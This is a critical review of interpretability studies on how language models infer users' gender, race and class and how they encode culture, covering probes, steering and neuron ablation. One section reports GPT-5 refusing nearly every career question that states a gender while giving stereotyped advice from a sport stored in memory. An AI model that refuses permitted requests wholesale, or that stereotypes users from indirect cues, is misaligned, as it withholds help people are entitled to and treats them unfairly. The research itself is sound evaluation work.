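Names are a harder test. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti used US census records to pick the 50 most common first names for each gender and 50 surnames each for Black and White Americans. They wrote 25 first-person prompts per name, such as "My name's Connor, nice to meet you". In Magistral, the probes identified gender from first names with an AUC of 0.989 and race from surnames with an AUC of 0.984. Results for the other models were similar.

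The correct answer in this test was the group that most people with the name belong to. If 60 of every 100 people with a surname were Black, a model that treated all of them as Black would get a perfect score but be wrong about the other 40.

For jobs, they wrote prompts for 50 occupations and compared the probes' scores with US labour statistics. The last two columns of the table show Spearman correlations, which are 1 when two lists have the same order and near 0 when the orders are unrelated.

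| Model | AUC on stated traits | Gender score and share of women in the job | Class score and hourly wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.999 | 0.866 | 0.396 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.990 | 0.823 | 0.701 |
| Magistral | 0.995 | 0.785 | 0.430 |

The gender scores closely follow the gender makeup of the workforce. The class scores follow wages only loosely, except in GPT-OSS. Qwen has the most accurate probes on stated traits but the weakest link between class scores and wages, so a probe's accuracy on stated traits is a poor guide to how well it transfers to indirect cues.

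For tastes, the researchers used an earlier survey in which 398 Americans had placed 59 items, including sports, foods, clothes, vehicles and kinds of music, on scales of gender, race and class. For each pair of items that the respondents had clearly separated, they checked whether the probe ordered them the same way, which would happen half the time by chance. GPT-OSS matched the survey on about 80 percent of pairs for gender and race and 68 percent for class.

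Scores varied a lot around the averages. GPT-OSS ordered every pair of names correctly by race, but only 60 percent of pairs of foods. Its class ordering was close to chance for clothes (51 percent) and music (53 percent). It ranked music from the Black end to the White end as rap, hip-hop, bluegrass, punk, techno, jazz, opera. This put bluegrass, a country style with mostly White performers, closer to the Black end than jazz. The wording of the prompts may also have affected some scores. For example, one sample sentence describes the "rich, beefy flavor" of a steak, and "rich" is one of the class probe's two labels.

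### What a two-way probe can miss

AUC, rank correlation and the share of matching pairs measure order, not how far a cue moves the model's internal state. Suppose a race probe gives +3 for "I'm Black", −3 for "I'm White", −0.9 for every surname common among Black Americans and −1.1 for every surname common among White Americans. The AUC for surnames is then 1, although the two groups of surnames differ by only 0.2 while the two statements differ by 6. Every surname also falls on the White side. Comparing the shift from a name with the shift from a statement would show how strong the inference from the name is.

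A probe with two classes, Black and White, also gives everyone a score. A user who mentions only a skateboard gets a race score, and so would Guadalupe Hernández, the Mexican American patient from the opening example, whose group isn't among the options. Such a probe could not have detected that Llama tends to classify White patients as Asian.

It's also unclear whether the probe picks up something about the user or something about the word. Word embeddings already linked first names to groups, though they contained no information about a user. The vector for "Jamal" might lie partly along the race direction for the same reason, in which case the probe would be detecting that overlap and not an inference about the user. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti trained their probes to ignore traits that the user attributes to somebody else, but in the name test all the names belonged to the user. Comparing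 "My name's Jamal" with "My neighbour's name is Jamal" would help separate the two explanations.

Even so, the transfer from labels to names is better evidence than a high score on labels alone. "Jamal" shares no words with "I'm Black", so a classifier that had only learned which words mark each label would have no basis for classifying the name.

### Steering the guess between Nigeria and France

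Bouchaud and Ramaciotti next tested whether steering along the directions changes what a model writes. At each of several steering strengths, they asked the model 100 times to guess whether the user's parents came from France or Nigeria. As they steered further along the race direction, the answers shifted from Nigeria to France, and steering the opposite way shifted them back. Steering along the gender direction changed the model's guess at the user's first name (Luna or Max), and steering along the class direction changed its guess at where the user lived (Manhattan or the South Bronx, a poor part of New York).

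Editing the representation of race changed an answer about a country, which is limited evidence for entanglement in the sense of dependence. The question contained no name or other cue, so the experiment can't show that a name affects the answer through the race direction. The researchers could test this by giving the model a surname, asking about the parents' country, and checking whether erasing the race direction shrinks the surname's effect.

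Overlap could produce the same result. If the direction for "White" points partly towards "France", adding the first adds some of the second, much as erasing one direction in the two-dimensional example lowered the reading on the other. The choice of countries matters too, because with only one mostly White country and one mostly Black country to choose from, any push along the race direction can only favour one or the other. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti acknowledge that the example is stereotyped and say they chose it to make the causal link visible.

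### How closely the associations follow the training text

Of the four models, only OLMo has public training text. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti searched a random sample of 10 billion tokens from it for passages about people doing particular jobs or sports, and drew a thousand passages for each. They had OpenAI's GPT-5 label each person's gender, and its labels closely matched a human annotator's on 250 passages. The share of women in the passages correlated with OLMo's gender scores at r = 0.795 for jobs and 0.776 for sports. The other three models' scores correlated similarly with text from Common Crawl, a collection of web pages that many developers train on.

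The two researchers describe this as a correlation and don't claim causation. Jobs fall in roughly the same order in the training text, the labour market and the models' scores, so any two of these three should agree. The researchers measured only gender. GPT-5 often had to rely on first names to tell who was a man or a woman, which would confound any study of race in the same passages.

A correlation also can't detect a shift that affects every job equally. If a model represented every occupation with 20 more women per 100 workers than its training text does, r would not change. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, found a shift of roughly this kind in the newer OLMo 3. They tested the base model of the 7-billion-parameter version and the model after each of three later training stages, using prompts that asked for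 stories about workers in 15 occupations without specifying gender.

The odds that the worker was a woman rose at every stage, to 2.31 times those of the base model after fine-tuning on example answers, 2.77 times after training on preferences and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning. The fine-tuning data had only 7.7 percent more female than male words, which Gadhia and colleagues consider too small a difference to explain the change, and it associated most of the 15 jobs mainly with men. However, the base model's differences between occupations persisted through training. The training text may therefore explain much of the ordering of jobs, but not how often a finished model assumes a woman.

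### Career advice from a stated gender and from a sport

In the preprint's behavioural test, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti gave the model 200 pairs of jobs, each with one stereotypically male and one stereotypically female job, and asked which would suit the user. In one version, the user stated their gender in the question ("As a man, should I try being a doctor or a nurse?"). In the other, the system prompt (standing instructions that the user doesn't see) recorded a sport the user plays, imitating the memory feature in commercial chatbots. The researchers chose the sports by the gender that their probes associated with each one.

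When a request stated a gender, GPT-5 refused to answer and asked for more context more than 98 percent of the time. When the system prompt mentioned a sport instead, it gave advice that depended on the sport. Its recommendations were stereotypical 82.7 percent of the time for male-associated sports and 62.5 percent of the time for female-associated sports.

The preprint defines these figures inconsistently. In the running text, both are shares of *male*-stereotypical jobs, but in the figure caption and methods section they are shares of stereotypical recommendations, grouped by the user's inferred gender. The second reading fits the design better. Under that reading, GPT-5 picked the "female" job 62.5 percent of the time for users with female-associated sports. The table uses the second reading and converts the figures to a common scale, assuming that the model always chose one of the two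 jobs.

| Model and cue | "Male" job, male cue | "Male" job, female cue | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, sport in memory | 82.7% | 37.5% | 45 points |
| GPT-OSS, stated gender | 68.1% | 38.2% | 30 points |

If the running text were right, the differences would be only 20 and 6 points. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti call the stereotyping in the two conditions equivalent, but the rows come from different models. GPT-5 refused so many prompts with a stated gender that almost no answers remained to compare with its answers to prompts about sports.

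GPT-5 refuses almost every question that states the label but follows the indirect cue, so an evaluator who used only the explicit questions would find no stereotyped advice. But a sport can affect career advice without the model inferring a gender. Boxing may suggest physical work directly, and nobody outside OpenAI can probe GPT-5's internal states to check. The label also appears in the user's question, while the sport appears in the system prompt. Writing "The user is a woman" into the memory would show whether GPT-5 refuses because of the label or because of where it appears.

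GPT-OSS also gave different advice for different names. When a first name was stored in its memory, the model suggested dance, hip-hop and zumba twice as often for female names as for male names. It suggested jiu-jitsu, taekwondo and powerlifting more than twice as often for male names. None of these advice tests used race, so they do not show how names associated with race affect, for example, mortgage decisions.

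### Probes that can return "no information"

*Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) had already addressed part of the forced-choice problem. Its probes cover 13 groups, including non-binary users and four races (Asian, Black, Hispanic and White), plus a class for "no information". The paper uses 14,000 conversations written from templates. In each, a simulated user introduces themselves, with or without stating a trait, and then asks for advice over six rounds about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits. Some of these items are neutral (bread) and others are stereotypical (miso soup for Asian users).

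When users had not stated their identity, all three models tested (Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2) shifted towards the stereotyped group, most clearly for gender and race. The probes had a "no information" option, so the result is not just an artefact of a two-way choice. For some groups, the shift happened even after the user had stated a different identity. In one example, Gemma identifies a man as a woman after he talks about clothing design.

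Neplenbroek and colleagues read the model's state after adding the unfinished sentence "I think the race of this user is" (or the equivalent for another trait) to the conversation. The model might guess the trait only because this sentence prompts it to. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti avoided this problem by taking their readings at the end of the user's own message, but their probes have no option for an unknown identity.

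### Synthetic dialogues and real ones

Other researchers have claimed that chatbots represent the people they talk to. Chen, Wu and colleagues, in *What Kind of User Are You?*, call the relevant directions in the residual stream a "User Model". An earlier study by Chen and others (2024) used probes on Llama-2-Chat to predict users' age, gender, education and class from synthetic conversations, with 94 to 98 percent accuracy. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained a simple classifier on the words and letter sequences of the same conversations, without a language model, and it reached 92 to 98 percent.

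The wording alone was therefore enough to produce the published scores. When Garg trained the classifier on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested it on those written by Llama, accuracy fell to 76–90 percent, so part of the signal was the writing style of the model that wrote the text. Garg concludes only that these accuracies can't establish that Llama has a representation of its users. The same objection applies to the near-perfect scores on stated traits in Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's study, but much less to their results for names, which come from texts without the labels.

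Real conversations give weaker results. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) used more than 34,000 conversations whose participants had reported their own characteristics, and trained probes on Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 to predict those characteristics. The best macro-F1 scores were about 40 out of 100 with all categories and about 70 with two balanced categories, where guessing would give 50. They also asked a larger model, Kimi K2.6, to guess the characteristics in words. On ethnicity it scored 68.4, below the 73.2 it would have got by always naming the most common group.

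Differences in advice between groups were often statistically significant but small. Where recommended salaries differed significantly, the largest gap between any two groups averaged $342 and never exceeded $883, while recommendations for two individual conversations could differ by $20,000. The topic of the conversation, such as job hunting or travel, predicted the advice better than the user's group did, though topic was partly a proxy for group.

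Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's results show what a model can infer from a clear hint, such as "My name's Connor", with little other text around it. The results probably overstate what a model infers in a typical conversation, which may be about travel, for example, and contain no such cue. Stored memory could narrow the gap, because a saved first name is available in every later conversation. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite an estimate that ChatGPT had stored the first names of 15 percent of its users by June 2024.

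According to *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026), the race a model infers from a text affects its answers more than the race the researchers meant the text to signal, in the cases where the effects are significant.

### Group opinions in Mistral-7B

*Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, preprint, August 2026) tests whether the way a model arranges groups internally matches how those groups differ in real life, and whether the model uses that arrangement when it answers. These tests go beyond checking whether a probe can find a group. Most of the work is on Mistral-7B.

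The real-life data come from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel, a series of US opinion surveys. Robbani split respondents into 169 cells, each defined by two traits, such as Asian Hindus or Democrats aged 18 to 29. The distance between two cells is the Wasserstein distance between their answers to the same question, averaged over questions. It measures what share of one cell's answers would have to move along the scale, and how far, to match the other's. If 10 percent of one cell's answers were one step higher than the other's and the rest were identical, the distance would be 0.1.

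On the model side, Robbani gave Mistral a sentence describing each cell and recorded its activations at 1,089 places, 1,024 of them attention heads. An attention block consists of several heads that each copy information between tokens separately. The distance between two cells here is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their activations. The score for each place, which Robbani calls fidelity, compares the two sets of distances:

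fidelity = Spearman correlation (survey distances, internal distances)

A high score means that cells with similar opinions have similar activations. The best heads scored up to 0.63, after a correction for selecting them from many candidates. Combinations of age and party, and of education and income, scored highest. Race and religion together scored lowest, at 0.21 to 0.32, and their score depended heavily on the wording of the sentence. The best head for that pair scored 0.16 with one template and 0.45 with another. One head had done well for every pair of traits, but once Robbani controlled for how similar the words themselves are ("Hindu", "Democrat"), it no longer scored significantly above zero for race and religion. The overall pattern, including the weakness for race and religion, also appeared in three versions of Qwen3-8B.

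Mistral's answers barely reflected this information. Robbani had it answer multiple-choice survey questions as a member of one group, then changed the identity in the prompt to another. Naming the right group brought the predicted answers only about 0.004 closer to that group's real ones, while the total error was about 0.37. This is the basis for the claim that a full change of identity moves predictions by less than 2 percent of their error.

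That comparison understates how responsive the model is, because much of its error has nothing to do with group differences. For cells defined by age and party, Mistral's answers were off by 0.300 on average, while a prediction that ignored the group and averaged the other cells' real answers was off by 0.133. More than half of Mistral's error there comes from misestimating how Americans in general answer, which no change of identity could correct. In one example, the real gap between age groups was 11 points and the gap in the model's answers was 1.7 points, about 15 percent of the real difference.

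To test whether the activations affect the answers, Robbani copied the outputs of all 32 heads in one layer from a prompt about one group into a prompt about another. This had the clearest effect for race and political ideology (p = 0.002), one of the pairs with the lowest fidelity, and no reliable effect in any layer for education and income, one of the pairs with the highest. For race and religion, copying only the head that had done well for every pair moved the predictions away from the target group's real answers in all 12 comparisons. The answers therefore may not depend on a location that closely matches real group differences, and steering there can make them worse.

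A probe on that head predicted the survey answers 21 to 31 percent more accurately than the model's own answers did. But it recovered almost none of the ranking of groups on a given question, and the average that ignored groups was still more accurate. The probe's extra accuracy must therefore come mostly from information about the questions.

The evidence on use is thin because it comes from one model, with 12 pairs of groups for each of six combinations of traits. Copying one layer at a time could miss information that several layers carry. The internal map was weaker in most cases once the prompt included a survey question (fidelity for education and income fell from 0.67 to 0.10). Robbani measured the probabilities of answer letters, not free text, so a model that gives nearly the same probabilities for every group might still write differently for each.

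Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's steering changed answers much more than Robbani's swaps did, but they changed the model's internal state directly and asked about identity itself, such as the user's name and the parents' country. Robbani changed words in the prompt and asked about opinions. A model could easily use a representation of race to guess where someone's parents came from but barely use it to predict their survey answers.

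## Language, country and culture inside the model

The groups in the last section were mostly American, and most of the text about them was in English. Iranians, Danes and Mexicans are each usually associated with a particular language, so a researcher who finds a neuron for one of these groups may have found a neuron for its language instead.

Languages don't correspond one-to-one with countries. Spanish is the main language of Spain, Mexico and much of Central and South America, so a prompt in Spanish could come from any of about twenty countries. Spain also has speakers of Catalan, Basque and Galician. In training text, though, a country and its language usually appear together. For example, Iranians write about Nowruz, the Persian new year, mainly in Persian, so a neuron that activates on one of those texts could be responding to the Persian words or to the holiday.

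Crossing language with topic would separate them:

| | About Nowruz | About Thanksgiving |
|---|---|---|
| Persian text | A language neuron and a culture neuron both activate | Only a neuron for Persian activates |
| English text | Only a neuron for Iranian culture activates | Neither activates |

Researchers rarely test all four cells of the table. One of the two neuron studies below compares Persian text about Iran with English text about America, which covers a diagonal. The other uses only English questions to find its neurons, which covers the bottom row. This difference probably explains part of their disagreement.

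### Subtracting language neurons from culture neurons

Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, paired each of six languages (English, German, Danish, Chinese, Russian and Persian) with one culture. They studied Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3.

They looked for language neurons first. They ran 100 million tokens of Wikipedia per language through each model and recorded how often each neuron's gate, one of the two readings that a gated neuron multiplies, was above zero. This gives six activation rates per neuron. Dividing each rate by the sum of all six gives shares q₁ to q₆, and the entropy of the shares measures how evenly the neuron spreads over the languages:

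H = −(q₁ ln q₁ + q₂ ln q₂ + … + q₆ ln q₆)

If a neuron is active on 60 percent of Persian tokens and 2 percent of tokens in each of the other five languages, its shares are 0.86 for Persian and 0.03 for each of the others, and its entropy H is about 0.64. A neuron that is equally active on all six languages has H = ln 6 (about 1.79), whether it is active on 60 percent of tokens or 3 percent. Namazifard and Galke kept the 1 percent of neurons with the lowest entropy, which in Llama 3.1 is about 4,600 of 459,000.

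They then repeated the procedure with texts chosen for their cultural content. Their collection, MUREL, combines 69 datasets and 85 million tokens of proverbs, idioms, poems, fairy tales, etiquette, slang and survey statements, such as the German for "family is important in my life". They labeled the 1 percent of neurons with the lowest entropy over these six sets "culture neurons". They then removed those that were also neurons for the matching language and called the rest "pure culture neurons". On average, these made up 57 percent of the culture neurons.

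Finally, they ablated each set of neurons by zeroing it and measured perplexity on held-out MUREL text. Perplexity rises when a model gives lower probability to the words that actually follow. Ablating a culture's neurons raised perplexity mainly on that culture's texts and hardly affected it on texts from the other five cultures. In Llama 3.1, the pure neurons alone accounted for about 76 percent of the effect. Zeroing the same number of random neurons barely changed perplexity.

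Namazifard and Galke conclude that much of what the models encode about culture is separable from language. Their design makes this hard to establish, because the search for neurons and the test both pair each culture with its own language. Ablating a neuron for colloquial German, like ablating one for German culture, would raise perplexity on the German texts but not on the Persian ones.

The subtraction should remove such neurons, but Wikipedia and MUREL differ in genre as well as in content. A neuron that activates on informal German but not on encyclopedic German is counted as a neuron for German culture. MUREL also deliberately includes dialect, formality and slang as linguistic elements of culture. One of its sources is a corpus of Swiss German, so the "German" set presumably covers more than one country. The cut-off adds some noise, since a neuron just inside the lowest 1 percent on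 MUREL and just outside it on Wikipedia is counted as a pure culture neuron.

They also report that no pure culture neuron is shared by all six cultures, and take this as a sign that cultural representations are highly specific. But this result follows almost directly from the method. A neuron that responded equally to all six cultures would have the highest possible entropy, so the search could never have selected it.

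### A replication that found mostly language neurons

In *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025) used the published code to repeat the procedure on the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. The last row of the table shows the share that remained after subtraction.

| | Danish | German | English | Persian | Russian | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
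| Culture neurons | 412 | 477 | 1,059 | 718 | 810 | 3,897 |
| Pure culture neurons | 60 | 80 | 644 | 264 | 221 | 2,462 |
| Share | 15% | 17% | 61% | 37% | 27% | 63% |

Across all six cultures, about half the neurons survived, not far from the original 57 percent, but two thirds of those were for Chinese culture. For Danish and German, nearly all the culture neurons were also language neurons.

Zeroing the pure neurons had little effect on perplexity, and the effect was no longer largest for the matching culture. Yamamoto and colleagues suspect that most of the neurons found with MUREL are language neurons. Zeroing any of the neuron sets also had little effect on the model's scores on multiple-choice questions about the cultures.

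The replication doesn't settle the matter, because Yamamoto and colleagues used the version of Gemma that Google had tuned to follow instructions, while Namazifard and Galke had used the base model. Settings such as the length of the input may also have differed. The multiple-choice questions were all in English, the language least affected by zeroing any of the sets, so they would have revealed little of any damage to the other languages. Still, if the original pure neurons stored facts about Denmark or Iran, the model should have answered fewer questions about those countries correctly after they were zeroed, even in English.

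### Keeping the language fixed

For their own search, Yamamoto and colleagues scored neurons by their effect on answers. They used BLEnD, a set of questions about everyday life in 16 countries and regions, such as what preschool children in the UK commonly eat as a snack. The multiple-choice version is entirely in English, so questions about different countries do not differ in language.

The score for a neuron with activation n, when the model gives the right answer probability P, is:

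score = n × ∂P/∂n

The second factor is how fast P changes as the activation changes. If n is 2 and P rises by 0.05 per unit, the score is 0.10, so zeroing the neuron would lower the probability of the right answer by roughly 10 percentage points. The estimate assumes that P changes in a straight line, which is only approximately true, but it scores every neuron in one pass through the model. Zeroing them one at a time would take around a million runs per question.

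A neuron might score high because it helps with multiple-choice tests in general, so the researchers subtracted its score on the same prompt with the question deleted and only the options left. A neuron might also score high because it responds to the country's name. To remove such neurons, they wrote reading exercises in which the answer is a country mentioned in the passage. In one, Matthew applies for internships in two countries, hears back from one, and the question is where he went. They excluded neurons that scored in the top 1 percent on these exercises. This filter would probably have removed many of the neurons in earlier sections, because they were chosen for promoting words like "Mexico" or "Asian".

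The remaining neurons were either "culture-general", which matter for questions about many countries, or "culture-specific", whose score for one country stands out from their scores for the others. Yamamoto and colleagues used questions about food, work and sport to find these neurons, and questions about education, family and holidays to test them. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after they zeroed the culture-general neurons, which make up less than 1 percent of the total.

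| Test | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday life (BLEnD) | 64 → 38 | 60 → 32 |
| Cultural knowledge (CulturalBench) | 78 → 62 | 71 → 37 |
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 80 → 75 | 77 → 52 |
| Whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI) | 75 → 73 | 64 → 49 |

Guessing would score 25 percent on the first two tests. In Gemma, the damage is mostly limited to culture, and zeroing random neurons lowered scores on those two tests by less than one point. Llama lost 25 points on common sense, so the neurons zeroed there can't be specific to culture. Some common-sense questions involve countries (one asks where ferrets are popular), but hardly enough to explain a loss that large.

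The researchers then asked open questions from BLEnD in the local language of each place, covering 13 languages. Zeroing the culture-general neurons, which they had found using English questions, lowered Gemma's accuracy from 51 to 43 percent and Llama's from 44 to 21. Zeroing random neurons lowered accuracy to 49 and 39 percent. The models therefore use some of the same neurons to answer questions about a culture in several languages. This is better evidence for separability than the subtraction. The questions covered facts about daily life, so the test doesn't show whether stereotypes also carry over between languages.

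Both the culture-general and the culture-specific neurons sit in the early and middle layers, whereas Namazifard and Galke's culture neurons were mostly in the upper layers. Yamamoto and colleagues offer a hypothesis from other work on multilingual models that early layers map each language into a shared form, middle layers work on the meaning, and late layers turn the result back into the language of the answer. If so, neurons that respond to the wording of Persian text would be concentrated in the early and late layers.

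In a further experiment, they trained Gemma on two general language tasks while updating only a tenth of its parameters. Its culture scores fell when they updated the blocks with the most culture-general neurons, and barely changed when they updated blocks with none. The two sets of blocks also differ in depth and type, so the neurons may not be the only reason for the difference in scores.

### Damage to related cultures

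Zeroing the neurons specific to one country also lowered scores for other countries. Yamamoto and colleagues ranked the 16 countries and regions by how much accuracy each lost, with 1 for the largest loss, and averaged the ranks over six models. If the losses were random, every average rank would be near 8.5.

| Neurons zeroed | Largest loss | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | Mexico (1.2) | Spain (3.8) | Indonesia (4.0) |
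| Spain | Spain (2.0) | UK (3.2) | Mexico (4.3) |
| UK | UK (1.2) | Spain (3.2) | US (5.2) |
| Iran | Iran (3.5) | Indonesia (4.0) | Azerbaijan (4.8) |
| Indonesia | Indonesia (1.2) | West Java (2.0) | Nigeria (7.0) |
| China | China (1.0) | Spain (3.7) | Azerbaijan (5.7) |

Each country's neurons matter most for that country, but editing what a model stores about Mexico also changes its answers about Spain. Yamamoto and colleagues attribute this dependence between countries to shared history, language or geography.

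The table only partly supports that. Spain ranks second for Mexican neurons, but it also ranks second for Chinese ones, with a slightly higher average rank (3.7 against 3.8). Spain is among the top three losses for three other countries' neurons and Indonesia for two, so their scores may simply be easy to damage. Ethiopia's losses rank low in every case (11.5 or more on average), perhaps because the models contained little information about it to lose. The clearest relation is between Indonesia and West Java, an Indonesian province.

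A shared language isn't enough to produce the effect. English is the official language of Nigeria, one of the countries in BLEnD. Yet Nigeria's average rank was 9.7 when British neurons were zeroed and 11.0 when American ones were, both below the middle. Zeroing Spanish neurons hurt performance on the UK more than on Mexico. Zeroing South Korean neurons gave North Korea a rank of 6.5, behind China, Indonesia and Spain.

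Spain and Mexico could also lose points together because they share some correct answers. If football is the right answer for both, a neuron that helps produce "football" affects both, even if the model does not treat Mexicans as Spaniards. Comparing the losses only on questions where the two countries' answers differ would test this.

Individual neurons seem to store particular facts rather than control a model's knowledge of a whole culture. The neuron with the highest score for Iran raised the probability of the right answer on only 38 percent of the questions about Iran that Gemma answered confidently and correctly, and it also scored high on questions about Azerbaijan. These results are mainly about knowledge rather than manners or values, because there was no clear pattern on NormAd, which tests whether models can judge if a character's behaviour is acceptable in a given country.

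### Measuring how cultures merge

When researchers asked GPT-4 what retired men in Azerbaijan like to do, it answered chess. The answer is plausible but fits a broad picture of the former Soviet Union better than anything particular to Azerbaijan. *Entangled in Representations* (Yu, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to introduce "cultural flattening", in which a model gives one culture the traits of a better-documented or neighbouring one. The paper's first version and its current one measure different things.

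In the first version, they had a model answer a question about a country, added up its activations over the nouns and verbs of the answer, and copied the sum into a second prompt in place of a dummy word. The second prompt made the model list related cultural items. For a question about popular holiday spots in Greece, the list included Rhodes, Crete and Mykonos, but also Istanbul. The list shows what the copied activations lead the model to produce, so the method is a more flexible version of the logit lens.

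To score flattening, they compared how often an item appeared in a country's list with how often it would appear if items were spread evenly:

expected count = (items in the country's list × total count of this item) / all items

distinctiveness = (actual count − expected count)² / expected count

An item's distinctiveness is zero when its actual count is below the expected count. The flattening score from China to South Korea adds up the distinctiveness for China of every item whose distinctiveness for South Korea is above zero.

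In an invented example, the lists contain 1,000 items, including 100 for China and 50 for South Korea. Mahjong appears 12 times, including 8 for China and 2 for South Korea. China's expected count is 1.2, so the distinctiveness is 6.8² / 1.2, or about 39. South Korea's expected count is 0.6, which gives about 3. Mahjong adds about 39 to the score from China to South Korea and about 3 to the score in the other direction.

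The score is sensitive to small counts. A single mention of mahjong in the South Korean list would still exceed 0.6 and add the full 39. A country with a short list also tends to receive low scores, however the model represents it, because the list has little room for other countries' items.

In Llama 3.1, the strongest links were between neighbours, such as from China to South Korea and from Iran to Azerbaijan. Assam, Azerbaijan and Ethiopia had narrow links overall. Yu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the models have too little distinctive knowledge of these places for much to merge.

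They also tested the answers themselves with multiple-choice questions whose wrong options were the right answers for other countries. A question about a popular family game in China might offer yutnori, which is Korean, or Monopoly. Llama 3.1 got 43 percent right. It chose the option from a country with a better-documented language 19 percent of the time and each of the other wrong options 18 percent of the time on average. The figures for Qwen2.5 were 20 and 16 percent. The preference is statistically significant over all questions, but small compared with the share of wrong answers.

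In the first version of their paper, Yu and colleagues write that the preference disappears for the least documented cultures. That holds for Llama 3.1 and for Aya Expanse, a multilingual model. But Qwen2.5 still chose the biased option more often on questions about those cultures (21 percent against 17), a difference marked as significant in their own table.

### The order in which a model settles on a culture

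The current version of the paper replaces the score with a method called CulTrace, which traces what a model represents at each layer as it produces an answer. Yu and colleagues kept a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and replaced the other two models with Gemma (4 billion) and Ministral (8 billion). They also replaced one of the two question sets with one built from an existing database of cultural facts.

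Yu and colleagues fine-tuned 102 language models as decoders, one for each layer of each model studied, to describe activations in ordinary sentences. Each prompt contains a question, then an instruction to think about the answer, give it in a single term and explain it. CulTrace takes the activations at the instruction rather than the question, so that the decoder cannot simply read the question and answer it. Another language model then labelled each description by whether it mentioned the topic, a culture or a specific answer.

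The decoded text usually mentioned the topic first, then the culture, then the answer. For a question about a festival dish in Ethiopia, it would tend to mention food in an early layer, Ethiopia in a later one, and a particular dish last. The order was similar in all three models.

The decoded text first named the right country at different layers. The table gives the average layer on the BLEnD questions for two models with about 35 layers each. The last column gives the grouping from the first version, based on how much text and data exist for each country's most widely spoken language.

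| Country | Ministral | Gemma | Resources of the main language |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 13.7 | 17.8 | High |
| United States | 13.8 | 14.4 | High |
| Spain | 18.7 | 18.4 | High |
| South Korea | 19.4 | 19.3 | Middle |
| Iran | 21.4 | 23.6 | High |
| Ethiopia | 21.4 | 22.7 | Low |
| Azerbaijan | 22.6 | 24.3 | Low |
| Algeria | 26.2 | 25.9 | High |

Countries that probably appear less in the models' training data come later, by as much as 12 layers, or a third of the network. The amount of text in a country's language is a poor guide to the amount of text about that country. Algeria, for example, counts as high-resource because Arabic does, yet it came last in both models.

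The questions name the country, so these depths measure how far into its layers a model starts using a stated country to work out the answer, not how far in it infers a country from an indirect cue. The decoder can also affect the result. If the fine-tuned Gemma is less likely to write "Algerian", the name will turn up later even when the activations contain it just as early.

Decoded text about poorly documented countries was also less accurate. On the second question set, Ministral's decoded text named the right country 63 percent of the time for the United States and 15 percent for Nepal. The figures for Llama were 58 and 29 percent. Gemma fit this pattern less well, with 62 percent for China and 37 percent for the United States, about the same as for Iran.

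In Ministral, the two most common wrong guesses for all ten countries, including the United States, were Inuit and Japanese. In Gemma, the Maasai of East Africa were among the top five errors for all ten. These errors don't look much like flattening into dominant cultures. The most likely explanation is that the decoders have a few stock examples of "a culture" and default to them when the activations don't indicate a specific one. Other errors do fit the idea of merging with neighbours or former rulers. Ministral's errors for Algeria include France and Morocco, and those for Azerbaijan include Russia and Iran.

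Two of the researchers checked 100 descriptions by hand. Their kappa, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give, was 0.86 for cultures and 0.48 for answers, though their raw agreement on answers was 96 percent. Kappa tends to be low when a label is rare, so probably only a few clear cases support the claim that the answer comes last.

### Whether the knowledge is missing or unused

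CulTrace suggests that models struggle with less represented cultures partly because their internal representations settle late, and sometimes on the wrong country. A 2026 study of mythological knowledge in 18 models instead locates the failure at the output. Both could be right about different questions. A model might easily store a well-documented myth that it fails to produce, while storing almost nothing about what Algerian children eat at school.

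The first version of Yu and colleagues' paper contains some evidence that models' activations hold useful knowledge missing from their answers. When they put the decoded items into the prompt and asked the question again, accuracy on BLEnD rose from 48 to 55 percent in Llama 3.1, from 47 to 49 in Aya Expanse and from 46 to 51 in Qwen2.5. Adding a sentence that named the culture did not help. There was no such gain on the other question set they used.

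A sharper test would use only questions that a model gets wrong. A researcher could train a probe to pick out the right answer on questions about some countries, then apply it to the middle layers on questions about others. If the probe finds the right answer for Algeria about as often as for Spain, the middle layers contain the answer and the model loses it later. To test whether late settling causes errors, the researcher could copy the activations from layer 26, where the model has settled on Algeria, back into layer 15 and rerun the remaining layers. Accuracy should rise if the model had run out of layers to look up the answer, and stay about the same if the error occurs at the output.

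Cultural steering, which adds a direction for a culture to the residual stream, could also help test whether a model has cultural knowledge it doesn't normally use. If adding a direction for Algeria improved the model's answers about Algeria, the knowledge must already have been in the model, since steering doesn't train it on new facts. Namazifard and Galke write that developers could selectively edit cultural knowledge, but all their edits set neurons to zero, which can remove an ability but can't reveal unused knowledge.

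### Naming a country and changing the language of the prompt

A user can signal a culture by naming a country or by writing in a particular language. The neuron studies suggest that models process these two cues differently. Behavioural evidence is mixed on whether matching the language to the culture helps. Yamamoto and colleagues cite Ying and colleagues (2025), who found that models do better on cultural questions when the prompt is in the culture's own language. They also cite the BLEnD paper, which found that this doesn't always hold for languages with little training data, where the model's weak command of the language may cancel the benefit.

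Similarly, in an audit of 840 answers from three models, stating a country changed the answers of all three, while changing the language of the prompt affected them differently. A test that varies only the language can therefore make one model look sensitive to culture and another insensitive, even though both change their answers when the user names the country.

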